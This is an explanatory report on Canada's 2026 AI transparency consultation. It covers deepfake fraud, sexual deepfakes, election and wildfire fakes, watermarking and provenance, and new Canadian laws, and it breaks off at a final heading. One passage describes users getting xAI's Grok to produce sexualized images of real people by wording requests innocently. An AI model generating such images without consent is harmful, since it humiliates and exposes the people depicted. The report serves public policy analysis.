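# Deepfakes and content provenance in Canada's 2026 AI transparency consultation

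## What did the Canadian government ask about AI-generated content?

From July 23 to September 23, 2026, the Canadian government held a public consultation on AI transparency, meaning what people can find out about the artificial intelligence systems around them and about what those systems produce. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, announced the consultation, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, ran it. One part dealt with AI-generated content, which is text, images, audio or video that an AI system made or altered. This broad category includes a product review written by a chatbot and a holiday photo with a stranger erased from the background. It also includes deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that falsely show a person or an event.

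The consultation grew out of *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, better known by its subtitle, "AI for All", which the government published on June 4, 2026. The government had asked the public in October 2025 what the strategy should contain, and it received more than 11,300 responses, along with 32 reports from a task force of 28 experts. In a single sentence, the strategy commits Canada to work on AI transparency, "including capabilities like watermarking of AI-generated content". It separately promises legal tools against deepfakes, alongside privacy and online safety law. The government was therefore already addressing deepfakes through both transparency and law, and the consultation is part of the transparency work.

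Solomon opened the consultation seven weeks later. In the news release, the Government of Canada (2026) invited answers from residents, businesses, researchers, civil society organizations and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups. It referred them to a discussion paper for background, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (Government of Canada, 2026). The paper covers five areas: identifying AI-generated content, letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system, giving them usable information about how AI systems work, tracking serious AI incidents, and tracking the activity of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). The chapter on AI-generated content comes first and, like the others, ends with four questions for the public.

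### The vocabulary

Suppose a man selling his condo photographs the empty living room and asks a photo app to add a sofa, a rug and some afternoon light. The company that trained the app's image model is the developer, and the company that built the app is the deployer, though a single firm often does both jobs. The seller is the user. The social network where he posts the picture is the platform, a service where people share and see content.

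If a seller uses an AI app to add furniture to a photo of a room, the app marks the photo by adding a machine-readable signal as it finishes the picture. The seller will probably never notice this signal. The network where the photo is posted labels it by showing buyers a notice under it that AI altered the image. Provenance is the photo's history, such as that it was taken with a phone on Tuesday, furnished by an app on Wednesday, and cropped on Thursday.

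The Government of Canada's discussion paper separates marking content when a system generates it from labelling it where people encounter it, noting that the two "serve different objectives". It does so because either can happen without the other. A platform that never checks for the mark may show a marked image without a label, and a platform can label an unmarked image if the person posting it discloses that they used AI.

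### The problem and two possible aims

The government dates the problem from November 2022, when generative AI systems began to dominate public discussion of AI. These systems let ordinary Canadians produce realistic audio, images and video in bulk, but also helped misleading and harmful material spread. People now see news reports, product reviews and videos online, often with no sign of whether a person, an AI system or both made them. Musicians are also affected, because AI-generated tracks that mimic prominent artists reach millions of listeners on streaming services.

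The government emphasizes deception more than any other concern. It acknowledges that false information is old, but generative AI has made it much cheaper and easier to produce, and fakes have already appeared in investment scams and during wildfire emergencies.

The Government of Canada sets out two views of what transparency should achieve and does not choose between them. The goal could be to tell Canadians whenever AI had a part in producing something or, more narrowly, to help them spot AI-generated content that misrepresents reality.

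Solomon's publicity for the consultation shows how much the broad and narrow views differ. The Canadian Press, in *Human or AI bot?* (2026), reported that the minister's online post featured an AI-generated video of Toronto's CN Tower taking off like a rocket. The broad view requires a disclosure because AI made the video, while the narrow view arguably doesn't, because hardly anyone would believe it. The furnished condo is harder to judge. Most buyers would forgive an added sofa, but if the app also removed a water stain from the ceiling, the picture misrepresents the condo, even though removing the stain may involve less AI than adding the sofa.

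The broad view runs into a difficulty of its own, which is deciding how much AI is enough. The government gives four cases on which it expects reasonable people to disagree:

- a smartphone photo that passes through AI processing on the phone before the phone saves it
- an article that a journalist drafts with AI and then substantially rewrites
- a real photograph that a designer alters with AI-assisted editing tools
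- a song with an AI-generated backing track under a musician's own vocals

Phone photos are awkward for any rule that covers all AI involvement. If on-device processing counts, a great many ordinary snapshots will carry a label that tells viewers very little about them. The government acknowledges that people may stop paying attention if labels are everywhere. It also warns that people who get used to labels may assume anything without one is authentic. The Canadian Bar Association later argued for a risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI, according to CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026).

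Disclosures can also vary in detail. A platform could show only a notice that AI was involved, or it could offer layers of information that let viewers find out what the AI did. The layered approach might help with some borderline cases, since "AI adjusted the lighting" and "AI generated this scene" describe very different uses of AI.

### The techniques and their admitted limits

The Government of Canada describes two ways of marking content that many developers already use. A hidden watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. In an image, the software changes some pixels too slightly for people to notice, but detection software can later find the pattern and identify the image as AI-generated. Google's SynthID works this way on images, audio, text and video. Provenance metadata leaves the picture or sound unchanged and records, in a separate part of the file, where the content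 came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has written a specification for attaching such metadata securely. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026).

The government considers these techniques comparatively well developed for images, audio and video. Text watermarks, however, are brittle and easy to remove, and many experts do not think they are ready for reliable use. This leaves a large gap in any plan to cover all AI-generated content, because the news reports and product reviews that the government cites as part of the problem are largely text.

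YouTube and Meta have policies on synthetic content. Platforms mostly rely on users to disclose that they used AI, then attach a notice to the post. Meta also labels content when its own systems detect signs of AI. It had already faced a dispute over how much AI use warrants a label, because its early labels appeared on pictures that people had only retouched. Critics complained that the label was too broad to mean anything, and Meta adjusted how it applied the policy.

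The government places public literacy alongside the technical methods, meaning efforts to teach people to recognize AI-generated and misleading content and to understand the labels they see. It names the national AI institutes, the research organization CIFAR and Canadian Heritage's Digital Citizen Initiative among the funders of these efforts.

The Government of Canada acknowledges that marking and provenance tools work best when the people who create content cooperate, and that "determined bad actors can strip or evade these signals". It concludes that catching deliberate deception may take different methods from those that support honest disclosure. This is the chapter's most important admission, because deliberate deception is also its main reason for concern. The condo seller who leaves his app's settings alone will produce a properly marked picture, but a fraudster with a fake video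 of a celebrity has every reason to remove the mark or use software that never added one.

A system that records where content came from could also help someone identify who made or published it, which raises concerns about privacy and freedom of expression. The government notes these concerns but leaves them unresolved.

The Government of Canada acknowledges that no Canadian rule yet requires companies that build or deploy generative AI to disclose what their systems produce. A voluntary code from 2023 recommends that developers provide a free and reliable way to detect what their systems generate. Bill C-34, which was before Parliament during the consultation, would require certain social media services to label some synthetic content. California, the European Union, South Korea and China already have binding rules for AI companies, but most of these rules are recent, and the government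 found only limited evidence on whether they have helped the public identify AI-generated content.

### The four questions

After all this the Government of Canada put four questions to the public. Closely paraphrased, they are:

1. Would it help you trust what you see online if you could tell whether AI or a person created it? When is it most important to know that AI created or modified something, and for what kinds of content, such as images, video or audio?
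2. What would best help Canadians determine when content is AI-generated? The examples on offer are invisible or visible watermarks, disclaimers and provenance metadata.
3. Who should be responsible for providing transparency about AI-generated content: developers, deployers or others? Why?
4. Is it already easy enough to tell when AI generated something, given the laws, the technical tools and the industry practices that exist today? If it isn't, what is missing, and what should the government do about it?

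The first question offers a choice between "AI" and "a person", but the journalist and the musician from a few pages earlier fit neither description. None of the four questions directly asks whether respondents want disclosure of all AI involvement or only a warning about content that misrepresents reality. The closest is the question about when it matters most to know. A respondent who had not read the discussion paper could easily miss that there were these two options.

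The question about techniques groups disclaimers and visible watermarks, which people can read, with hidden watermarks and file metadata, which they can't. A respondent who favours either of the latter has only part of a solution, because somebody still has to run the detector or open the metadata and then show the result to the person looking at the picture.

When the government asks about responsibility, it names developers and deployers but includes platforms only under "others". That is a little odd, because the labelling duty in Bill C-34 would apply to social media services and not to the companies whose AI systems generated the content. The discussion paper mentions this gap. Probably the most practical issue the question could help settle is whether a duty on platforms is enough, or whether developers and deployers should also have to act before the content reaches a platform.

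### What the government left open

The last of the four questions lists actions the government could take. It could pass laws or regulations, or support technical standards so that one company's detector can read another company's marks. It could issue guidance or voluntary codes of conduct, pay for research and development, or fund literacy programmes. It could also use procurement, for instance by requiring companies that sell to government to have their image software mark what it generates. Only legislation would create obligations for the whole market. The Government of Canada expects an effective approach to combine several of these instruments, but it does not say which.

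The government says the strategy commits it to working on AI transparency but "does not predetermine the outcomes". The consultation was meant partly to inform whether Canada needs further action at all. For all five areas, the government also asked where action would be premature, how any measures should allow for small and medium-sized businesses, how federal measures could fit with provincial and foreign ones, and how to design them for a technology that keeps changing.

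Commentators differed on whether the consultation would lead to new rules. The Logic reported in *Ottawa wants the public’s input on AI transparency rules* that the government was not yet suggesting any specific measures. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) warned clients that new legislation could follow, though the consultation did not settle whether it would. HR Reporter, which writes for personnel managers, described the consultation as a search for feedback on "how to regulate deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents" and took it as a sign that federal disclosure duties for employers were coming. The discussion paper gives little support to either of HR Reporter's claims, since it treats regulation as one option among several and contains no proposal for employers.

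The government asked how people might learn that AI was used to make a picture, a video or a piece of text. None of its four questions uses the word "deepfake" or asks whether Canada should ban deepfakes. The chapter mentions them as an example of harm, in a case study on fraud. Parliament had already addressed some deepfakes in the recently passed Bills C-16 and C-25 before the consultation opened. Respondents could have asked for a wider ban under the heading of regulatory measures.

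People could answer through an anonymous online survey or in writing. HR Reporter noted that the government would treat submissions as public documents, might post them online, and had promised to publish a summary called a What We Heard report. According to BetaKit's *Have thoughts on AI transparency?*, the government also said it might use AI to process the survey responses.

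## How much harm are deepfakes doing in Canada?

No one has a national figure for the harm deepfakes do in Canada. The federal fraud centre sorts its reports by type of scam and the police sort theirs by offence, so neither counts deepfake cases separately. The available evidence comes from individual cases, a few surveys, a federal investigation and two studies of the 2025 election. The evidence of harm is strongest for people who lost money to scams and for people, many of them women and children, whose faces were used in sexual images. Fakes also circulated during the election and recent wildfires, but there is much less evidence that they changed what anyone did.

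In November 2025 Samir Chhabra, a director general at the industry department, told senators that deepfakes raised concerns about public trust, democratic institutions, public safety, fraud and the use of people's likenesses without consent. He gave no figures for any of these in his opening remarks (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2025).

### Fraud

The Government of Canada mentions an Ottawa couple who lost a significant sum in 2023 after following the advice of a deepfake. CTV News' *All our dreams are gone* describes what happened to the couple, retirees Doug and Victoria Lloyd. They saw a video in which Elon Musk appeared to promote an investment, followed a link and left their phone number, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1276* dates to early October. A caller passed them on to a "financial advisor", who spent hours a day on the phone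 with Doug Lloyd and sometimes chatted about his own wife and dog. Lloyd has a disability that makes computers hard to use, and the advisor pressed the couple to let him control their laptop remotely. By late November their account seemed to hold about $500,000, but when Lloyd tried to withdraw most of it, the advisor became angry. The couple had lost $177,023, all of it borrowed on a line of credit.

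The scammers used the deepfake to get a phone number, and a person did everything after that by phone. A notice saying that AI had made the video might have stopped the Lloyds at the first step, but the scammers were never going to add one. A notice probably wouldn't have helped later, because Lloyd carried on even after his friends told him outright that this was a fraud.

Others have lost far more. An 86-year-old Ontario woman lost $900,000 after seeing a fake video of Prime Minister Mark Carney on Facebook, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organization's AI incident monitor. Money.ca's *Ontarian loses $1.7M in a cryptocurrency scam that used an AI video* describes a woman in Markham, Ontario, who started with $250 after watching another fake Musk video and eventually lost $1.7 million. These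 cases show that the harm can be ruinous, but not how common it is.

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which collects fraud reports from across the country, is the best place to look for losses to deepfake fraud, but neither of the breakdowns cited here has an entry for deepfakes. Its *Top 10 frauds in 2025* (2026) gives more than $704 million in reported losses for the year, including $351 million from investment fraud. Its *Fraud Trends* (2026) puts losses from all types of fraud in the first half of 2026 at about $351 million, including $139.6 million from investment fraud.

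CP24's *Canadians have already lost $103 million to crypto investment scams this year* (2025) comes closest to linking deepfakes to these totals. Cryptocurrency accounted for more than 70% of reported investment fraud losses in 2024, and most of those crypto frauds involved AI-altered videos. Deepfakes therefore probably play a part in a large share of the losses. But we can't tell from this how much people would have lost without them, because scammers also use fake websites, fake account balances and patient phone calls. Reported investment losses are also running below last year's pace, even though video generators keep improving.

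Reported losses are certainly lower than actual losses. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that people report only 5% to 10% of fraud. The Nova Scotia Securities Commission's *Top 3 investment frauds to watch out for 2026* lists deepfake impersonation among the province's most common investment frauds. It applies the Centre's estimate to $275 million in losses reported over nine months and suggests that actual losses could be $5 billion. This assumes that the average unreported fraud costs as much as the average reported one. If people are more likely to report large losses than small ones, $5 billion is too high.

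#### The KPMG survey

The discussion paper's only figure for businesses comes from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that also sells fraud prevention services. From February 4 to 13, 2026, KPMG surveyed owners and senior executives at 251 Canadian companies with annual revenue of at least $50 million, through a business panel run by the Angus Reid Group. The government uses the version of the result in KPMG's *AI fraud hits Canadian companies bottom lines* (2026), which reports that 72% said they had lost between one and five percent of their profits to AI-powered fraud in the past 12 months. KPMG's *Fraud in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the same 72% lost "up to 5 per cent", which could include a company that lost almost nothing.

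KPMG also reports that 81% of the companies had experienced AI-powered fraud, and one of its two accounts says that this includes attempts. If this figure and the share reporting losses both refer to all 251 companies, then roughly nine in ten of those that faced an AI-powered attack, successful or not, lost at least 1% of their profits to it, which would be a remarkably high proportion.

A survey like this can show that executives are worried and believe AI is costing them money, but it can't establish that AI caused the losses. A finance department may know exactly how much it lost to a fake invoice, but it usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the accompanying email. KPMG's respondents said that telling authentic content from AI-generated content was one of their biggest challenges in identifying these attacks. Companies also lost money to fraud before anyone blamed AI.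 KPMG's *Deepfakes pose major fraud risks to Canadian businesses* (2024) reported that fraud and other crime of all kinds had cost nearly nine in ten companies up to five percent of their profits. Some of the losses in the 2026 survey may be of the same kind, but now attributed to AI.

Much of this fraud doesn't involve deepfakes. The most common attack was an AI-written phishing email or chat message, which 60% of companies reported, followed by deepfake documents at 39% and calls in an executive's cloned voice at 24%. The discussion paper mentions only the documents and the calls. Labels would do little to prevent any of the three. More practically, the Anti-Fraud Centre advises checking any change to payment details with the person or business concerned, using contact information you already have.

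#### A rule that relied on advertisers

Meta has already tried labels that depend on the advertiser's honesty. In January 2025 it began requiring advertisers to declare digitally created or altered media in ads about politics, elections and social issues, and it labels the declared ads "Digitally created". In *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group that monitors online politics, identified 100 Facebook pages running scam ads during that spring's campaign. The ads imitated CBC and other news outlets and often featured deepfakes of Carney promoting a fake investment platform. They generally carried no AI label, and most of the scammers hadn't declared them as political either.

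Meta took down many of the ads and pages, but more than a third of the pages were still up when the campaign ended, and new pages sometimes posted the same ads the next day. Even a perfect labelling system would leave the scam running, so if Meta can recognize a deepfake of the prime minister selling a fake investment, it should remove the ad rather than label it.

### Sexual deepfakes

National statistics on sexual deepfakes are even more limited. Statistics Canada's *Police-reported incidents of online child sexual exploitation in Canada, 2024* (2026) counts 16,905 incidents, with the rate down 16% from 2023. This total combines luring, the sharing of intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so it doesn't show how many incidents involved deepfakes, and it excludes adult victims. Statistics Canada's *Police-reported online child sexual exploitation* reports that 78% of the victims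 of online sexual offences against children were girls. The median age of people accused of sharing intimate images without consent was 14.

One police case suggests how many people a few offenders can reach. Ottawa police began investigating in September 2025 after a single complaint, and by May 2026 they had identified at least 50 victims across Canada, aged 16 to 55, according to CP24's *Ottawa police charge 2 men for alleged use of AI deepfakes* (2026). The charges against the two men are allegations. Police said the material included deepfakes but was not limited to them, so fewer than 50 people may have appeared in deepfakes.

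The largest known episode involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let people edit images on X, including other people's photos. Users soon found they could get sexualized pictures of real people by wording their requests innocently. The federal Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation in January 2026 and published the results on June 11.

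Estimates of the scale vary widely. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites news reports of 1.8 million sexualized images worldwide between December 29 and January 8. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 3 million for the same days, including more than 23,000 of children. The only Canadian number is the 126 posts that X had removed by March 6, after users in Canada reported them and the company judged them to be child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent. This is a minimum, because it leaves out images that nobody in Canada reported, and xAI had no reliable way to produce a count for its separate Grok app. The Commissioner took no position on the number of images but concluded that such images were present.

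The Commissioner found that both companies had broken federal privacy law. They had no valid consent from the people shown, and a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to offer a tool that could make such images without consent. The companies disagreed and argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. They said their fixes had cut violations by about half, but the Commissioner noted that they gave no baseline. They agreed to outside audits but refused to suspend the image tool while they proved that their safeguards worked. The Commissioner considered the matter unresolved, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains that current law gives him no power to issue orders.

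Grok is also a clear test of whether labelling prevents harm. The problem arose mainly through the chatbot's own account on X, which posted the images in public replies. Anyone who saw one of those replies could tell that AI had made the picture, but the person in it was still harmed. A label might protect someone's reputation if a copy reached an employer who would otherwise think it was real. But it doesn't lessen the humiliation, and blackmailers can threaten to send a labelled image to someone's family as easily as an unlabelled one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada thought that strong safeguards before launch could likely have prevented the images.

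### The 2025 federal election

The Media Ecosystem Observatory concluded that the integrity and outcome of the April 2025 election were not compromised. It based this on surveys, social media data, tips from the public and its own monitoring. The scam ads, which aimed to steal money, were one of only two incidents it rated "moderate", the highest rating it gave during the campaign. In its survey, 24% of Canadians said they had seen a post or page posing as a real news outlet in the past month. Of those, 58% said they spotted the fake immediately and the rest said they realized later. The survey couldn't count people who never realized, and another 24% of all respondents weren't sure whether they had seen one. The researchers also read 770 comments under the ads, and about three-quarters of them called the ads fake.

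In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) measured how common AI images were by running detection software on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from April 24 to 29. The software flagged 5.9% of the images. In a test on 1,220 images they had checked by hand, it correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. At those error rates, the true share would be closer to 6.6%, and about one in eight of the flagged images would be real.

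Those numbers are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image. About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. On X, 7.9% of the images were flagged, but the flagged images drew only 0.5% of all views, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Realistic images that imitated news were rare but got more views than most other types of political image. Livernoche and colleagues consider these the real danger. Their study did not cover video or Facebook, where most of the scam ads ran.

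The false story that Carney had ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which drew more than 19 million views on X, shows how little a label can sometimes do. Some posts used AI-generated pictures of the two men together, and many of those posts carried a warning from other users that the image was fake. Other posts used genuine photos from 2013 of Carney with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell. An accurate AI label would have identified the fake pictures, but it would not have applied to the real photos used to support the same false story. Researchers have separately run experiments to test whether labels change what people believe.

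Public fear of deepfakes has far exceeded their measured effect. Before the vote, 84% of Canadians were at least moderately concerned about misleading AI content, and 81% were afterward. The Media Ecosystem Observatory warns that the trend could be "catastrophic" for public opinion and trust in future elections. This forecast could prove right, as the group expected deepfakes to become more convincing by the next campaign.

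### Wildfires

In August 2025, the BC Wildfire Service warned the public about AI-generated pictures of fires. It shared two images of aircraft fighting flames and said they misrepresented the terrain and the fires' size and behaviour, according to Lethbridge News Now's *BC Wildfire Service warns AI photos spread misinformation and uncertainty* (2025). A self-described "digital creator" had posted one of them on Facebook. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* (2025) notes that comments under such images suggest some viewers thought they were real.

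The problem came back the next year. CTV News' *Be wary of AI-generated wildfire images, B.C. officials warn* (2026) describes a fake picture of a helicopter beside a plume of smoke that someone had attributed to the Wildfire Service. In August 2026, as thousands of British Columbians returned home after more fires, misinformation researchers warned that profiteers and foreign operatives were exploiting the crisis (Daflos, *B.C. wildfires being exploited by bad actors, Russian operatives, profiteers*, 2026).

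The most serious fear is that fake wildfire images will lead someone to stay when they should leave, or flee when they should stay. Some of the fakes exaggerated the fires and others played them down, and the Wildfire Service said that such images can affect evacuation decisions, according to PetaPixel's *Wildfire Service Condems AI Images Spreading on Social Media* (2025). The worry is reasonable, but so far there is only evidence that people were fooled by a picture, not that it changed their decision to stay or leave.

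Labels are more likely to help here than with fraud or sexual images, because a creator who wants attention may well use an ordinary image app and leave its hidden mark in place. If Facebook checked for the mark and put a notice on the picture, someone deciding whether to evacuate would at least know to look for the official fire map. This would work only if the app adds a mark and the mark survives the upload.

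## What does Canadian law already say about deepfakes, and what is before Parliament?

Canadian law punishes people who spread certain deepfakes, but no federal law in force requires anyone to label AI-generated content. The federal rules aimed at deepfakes date from June 18, 2026, five weeks before the consultation opened, when two bills received royal assent and became law. Bill C-16 deals with sexual deepfakes, and Bill C-25 with fakes of politicians and election officials. A third, Bill C-34, would require social media services to label some synthetic content. A House of Commons committee is still studying it.

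Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, so investment scams like the one that caught the Lloyds were already illegal, but sexual deepfakes needed a new offence.

### Sexual deepfakes

Parliament made it a crime to share intimate images without consent in 2014, after the suicides of teenagers Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, whose images had circulated online. The offence covered "a visual recording of a person" who was nude or engaged in sexual activity, but its definition did not mention fakes. The offence applied only if the person could reasonably expect privacy both at the time of the recording and when someone shared it.

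That omission decided a Halifax case, the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R v MSK* (2026). A man took photos from the social media of five women he had gone to high school with. He used software, including Undress and Clothoff.io, to make them appear naked, then sent the results to some of the women and to another person. He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture. The only question left for trial was whether the fakes were "intimate images".

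Judge Bronwyn Duffy accepted much of the prosecution's case. She found the fakes realistic, and she thought people who post ordinary clothed photos on Facebook can reasonably expect that nobody will turn them into such fakes. The prosecution also had a useful precedent from Ontario's appeal court, which had ruled that a FaceTime call counts as a recording even if nobody can replay it. That ruling suggested that "recording" could cover new technology.

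The judge acquitted him of the charge anyway, on March 9, 2026. She found that a nude body generated by AI was not a recording of the woman whose face was on it. Parliament was considering a bill to cover such images, which she thought made little sense if the law already covered them. She also reasoned that people are entitled to know in advance what is criminal. An Ontario judge had reached the same result in 2025 in a case about a picture of a woman's head on someone else's naked body.

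The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia also considered an objection from Robert Diab, a law professor, that a narrow reading of the law would let a man post a nude photo of his partner and escape liability by doctoring it first. His criticism of the old wording is fair, but it is probably a better reason to change the law than to convict someone under it. The justice minister also saw the case as a reason to change the law, telling MPs that courts rarely point out the need for new legislation so clearly, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca.

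The gap affected adults rather than children, because the law on child sexual abuse material already covered any "visual representation". Courts in Quebec and British Columbia had sentenced people under that law for deepfakes.

#### What Bill C-16 changed

Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, added a second definition of an intimate image to section 162.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985). Since July 18, 2026, the offence has also covered a visual representation made by any electronic or mechanical means, including AI software. The image must show an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity, and be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". The privacy test for real recordings does not apply to these fakes, so prosecutors no longer have to argue about when or how a fake was "recorded".

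The summary of *Bill C-16* did not include the words "nearly nude" when the government introduced the bill, but Parliament added them before passing it. The addition could matter a great deal for image tools that will not undress someone completely but will put them in transparent underwear.

The maximum sentence on indictment, the procedure for serious cases, doubled from five years to ten, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16*. Threatening to share an intimate image is now an offence with the same maximum. This fills a second gap described in the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act*, since many blackmailers never carry out the threat. Under the Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), if an intimate image was part of an offence, the judge must also order whoever controls the computer system to delete it within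 48 hours of the order. The image may already have been online for months when the order is made.

The offence Parliament passed covers publishing, distributing, selling, advertising and threatening. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not commit it, although some MPs described the bill as criminalizing the creation of deepfakes. A defence for conduct that serves the public good might protect someone who shows a fake to the police.

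The realism test keeps cartoons and images with crudely pasted heads out of the criminal law. In January, the legal blog privacylawyer.ca (2026) noted that Parliament could have made the definition broader but had to consider freedom of expression, which protects even the sharing of intimate images to some degree.

If AI labels become common, this test could protect people who label their deepfakes. Suppose a man posts a realistic fake nude of his former girlfriend with the caption "made with AI". His lawyer could argue that nobody was likely to mistake it for a recording. The prosecutor could reply that the test concerns the picture, not the caption, and that other people will copy the picture without the caption. A court could accept the defence's argument, but the prosecutor's is better, because the Grok images humiliated people even though everyone could see where they came from.

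### Politicians and election officials

Bill C-25, the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), rewrote an older impersonation offence. That offence applied to people who posed as a candidate, a party representative or an election official, or who got someone else to do so. It did not clearly cover someone who made a fake recording of a candidate.

Section 480.1 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000) now also makes it an offence to create or distribute an image that people are likely to mistake for an image of a protected person, a similarly convincing imitation of their voice, or audio that falsely represents what they said. In every case, the accused must have intended to mislead. The change took effect on June 18, 2026, the day of royal assent.

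The protected people include party leaders, candidates, people seeking a nomination or a party leadership, and election officials. The legal test does not require a fake to be sophisticated or made with AI, although BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* uses the government's description of the ban. A talented impressionist who records a fake message from a party leader could be as guilty as someone who uses a voice-cloning app, and a crude fake counts if people are likely to believe it.

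Today, the section would probably cover the fake Carney investment videos that circulated during the 2025 campaign. Carney leads a registered party, the videos imitated him, and the scammers meant to mislead. The section applies whether or not they cared about the election. However, the scammers may be hard to find, and the section does not require Facebook to label or remove their ads.

The section doesn't cover fakes that show nobody on the list, such as an AI-generated news anchor announcing that voting has moved to Tuesday. But Bill C-25 created another offence that could apply. It covers anyone who knowingly makes false statements about matters such as who may vote, where and when people vote, or what the results are, intending to affect or disrupt an election. The offence applies whether the statement is made in a deepfake, a leaflet or a phone call.

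Both offences carry up to five years in prison and a $50,000 fine on indictment. The Government of Canada can also impose administrative penalties under the Act without a criminal trial, but not for the impersonation offence, so prosecutors have to prove each impersonation case in court. That will be slow in a campaign that lasts about five weeks.

There is an exception for satirists, but the accused has to establish that the work was "manifestly for the purpose of parody or satire". That seems a heavy burden when the satire was realistic enough to be mistaken for real, although the prosecution must still prove an intent to mislead.

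### Provincial laws and the voluntary code

Victims who want compensation rather than a prosecution can turn to provincial law, but their prospects depend on the province they live in. British Columbia's intimate-image law covers deepfakes (Voice Online, *New legislation will help protect against sharing of intimate images without consent*). In March 2026 the province raised the maximum that victims can claim through its Civil Resolution Tribunal from $5,000 to $75,000 (Burns, 2026, *B.C. boosts compensation for intimate-image abuse victims*).

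Manitoba had also extended its law to convincing fakes, and ARPA Canada, a Christian advocacy group, describes a further bill there that covers nearly nude images and threats. Nova Scotia's opposition NDP responded to the Halifax acquittal within weeks by announcing a bill to add AI-generated images to the province's law (*NDP cyber-protection updates protect women and girls from deepfakes, online harassment*, 2026).

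These laws help people after somebody has shared an image of them, but they don't help viewers work out whether an image is real. The only federal measure aimed at that is the industry department's voluntary 2023 code of conduct. Developers that sign it agree to provide a free way to detect content their systems produce, such as watermarking, with priority given to audio and visual content. The code has no penalty for developers that sign and do nothing. The commitment is also only to provide a means of detection, so a developer could meet it fully even if most people never learned that the detector existed.

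### Bill C-34 and its labelling duty

Bill C-34, the House of Commons of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would create the first federal duty to label. Marc Miller, the culture minister, is responsible for the bill, which had its first reading on June 10, 2026. It would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. Most of the public argument has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and the labelling provisions have received much less attention.

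The definition of synthetic content in section 2 of the proposed Digital Safety Act covers audio or visual representations "of a person, object, place, entity or event" (*Canada's Bill C-34*, 2026, on the lawyer Barry Sookman's website) that people are likely to mistake for authentic recordings. In a June post, privacylawyer.ca (2026) noted that the definition includes mechanically altered as well as AI-generated material, so a skilled Photoshop fake could count.

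The definition therefore follows the narrower of the discussion paper's two aims, which is to help people spot content that misrepresents reality. The fake wildfire pictures in British Columbia would meet the definition, but the minister's video of the CN Tower taking off probably would not. The definition excludes text, so an AI-written product review would need no label.

#### Who would have to label what

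Sections 37 and 38 would require operators of regulated social media services to label synthetic content that meets criteria in the regulations, and to carry out any other labelling measures the regulations add, according to *Canada's Digital Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Blakes. The definition in section 2 therefore sets only the outer limit of what services could have to label. Regulations could require labels on nearly everything within that definition or only on, say, realistic fakes of public figures. Services would have nothing to label until the regulations set those criteria.

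Section 39 would require a service to label content that it reasonably believes bots or automated accounts have artificially amplified. Blakes mentions no further criteria for this duty, which makes it more definite than the one on synthetic content. The duty applies whether or not the content is fake. If bots had amplified the genuine photos of Carney and Ghislaine Maxwell, the photos would have needed a label, but viewers would have learned from it only about the bots, not that the story was false.

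The duty to label synthetic content would fall on social media services, not on the companies that build image generators. According to privacylawyer.ca, separate rules would require operators of AI chatbots to stop their systems from posing as humans or licensed professionals and from encouraging self-harm. X might therefore have to label a realistic picture that Grok posts in a public reply, while xAI could provide the same picture without a label in its separate Grok app.

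This leaves social media services to identify synthetic content that nobody was obliged to mark.

#### Private messages and the duty to look

Section 11 excludes private messages. This is sensible, since companies would otherwise have to inspect people's conversations, but it leaves out many of the places where deepfakes cause harm. This part of the bill would not cover images sent directly to particular people, as in the Halifax case, or a cloned voice message from a supposed grandchild.

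Under section 12, operators have no duty to search proactively. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, another law firm's summary, describes this as a limit on searching for harmful content, with a possible exception for technology that stops people uploading child sexual abuse material. "Harmful content" is a separate term in the bill with seven categories, including intimate content shared without consent. Much synthetic content, such as a fake picture of a forest fire, may not fit any of them.

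It is therefore unclear how hard a service would have to look for synthetic content. If it can wait for users to report a fake, the label may come after most people have seen the picture. If the regulations require it to check every upload for a known watermark, the duty would be much more useful, but the service would have to scan a great deal of lawful content. The regulations will have to specify which approach applies, and that choice will probably affect the public more than the wording of the definition.

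The Commission could fine social media services millions of dollars, according to the Canadian media policy blog MediaPolicy.ca (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026), so operators would have reason to take the duty seriously once it exists.

#### How much is still undecided

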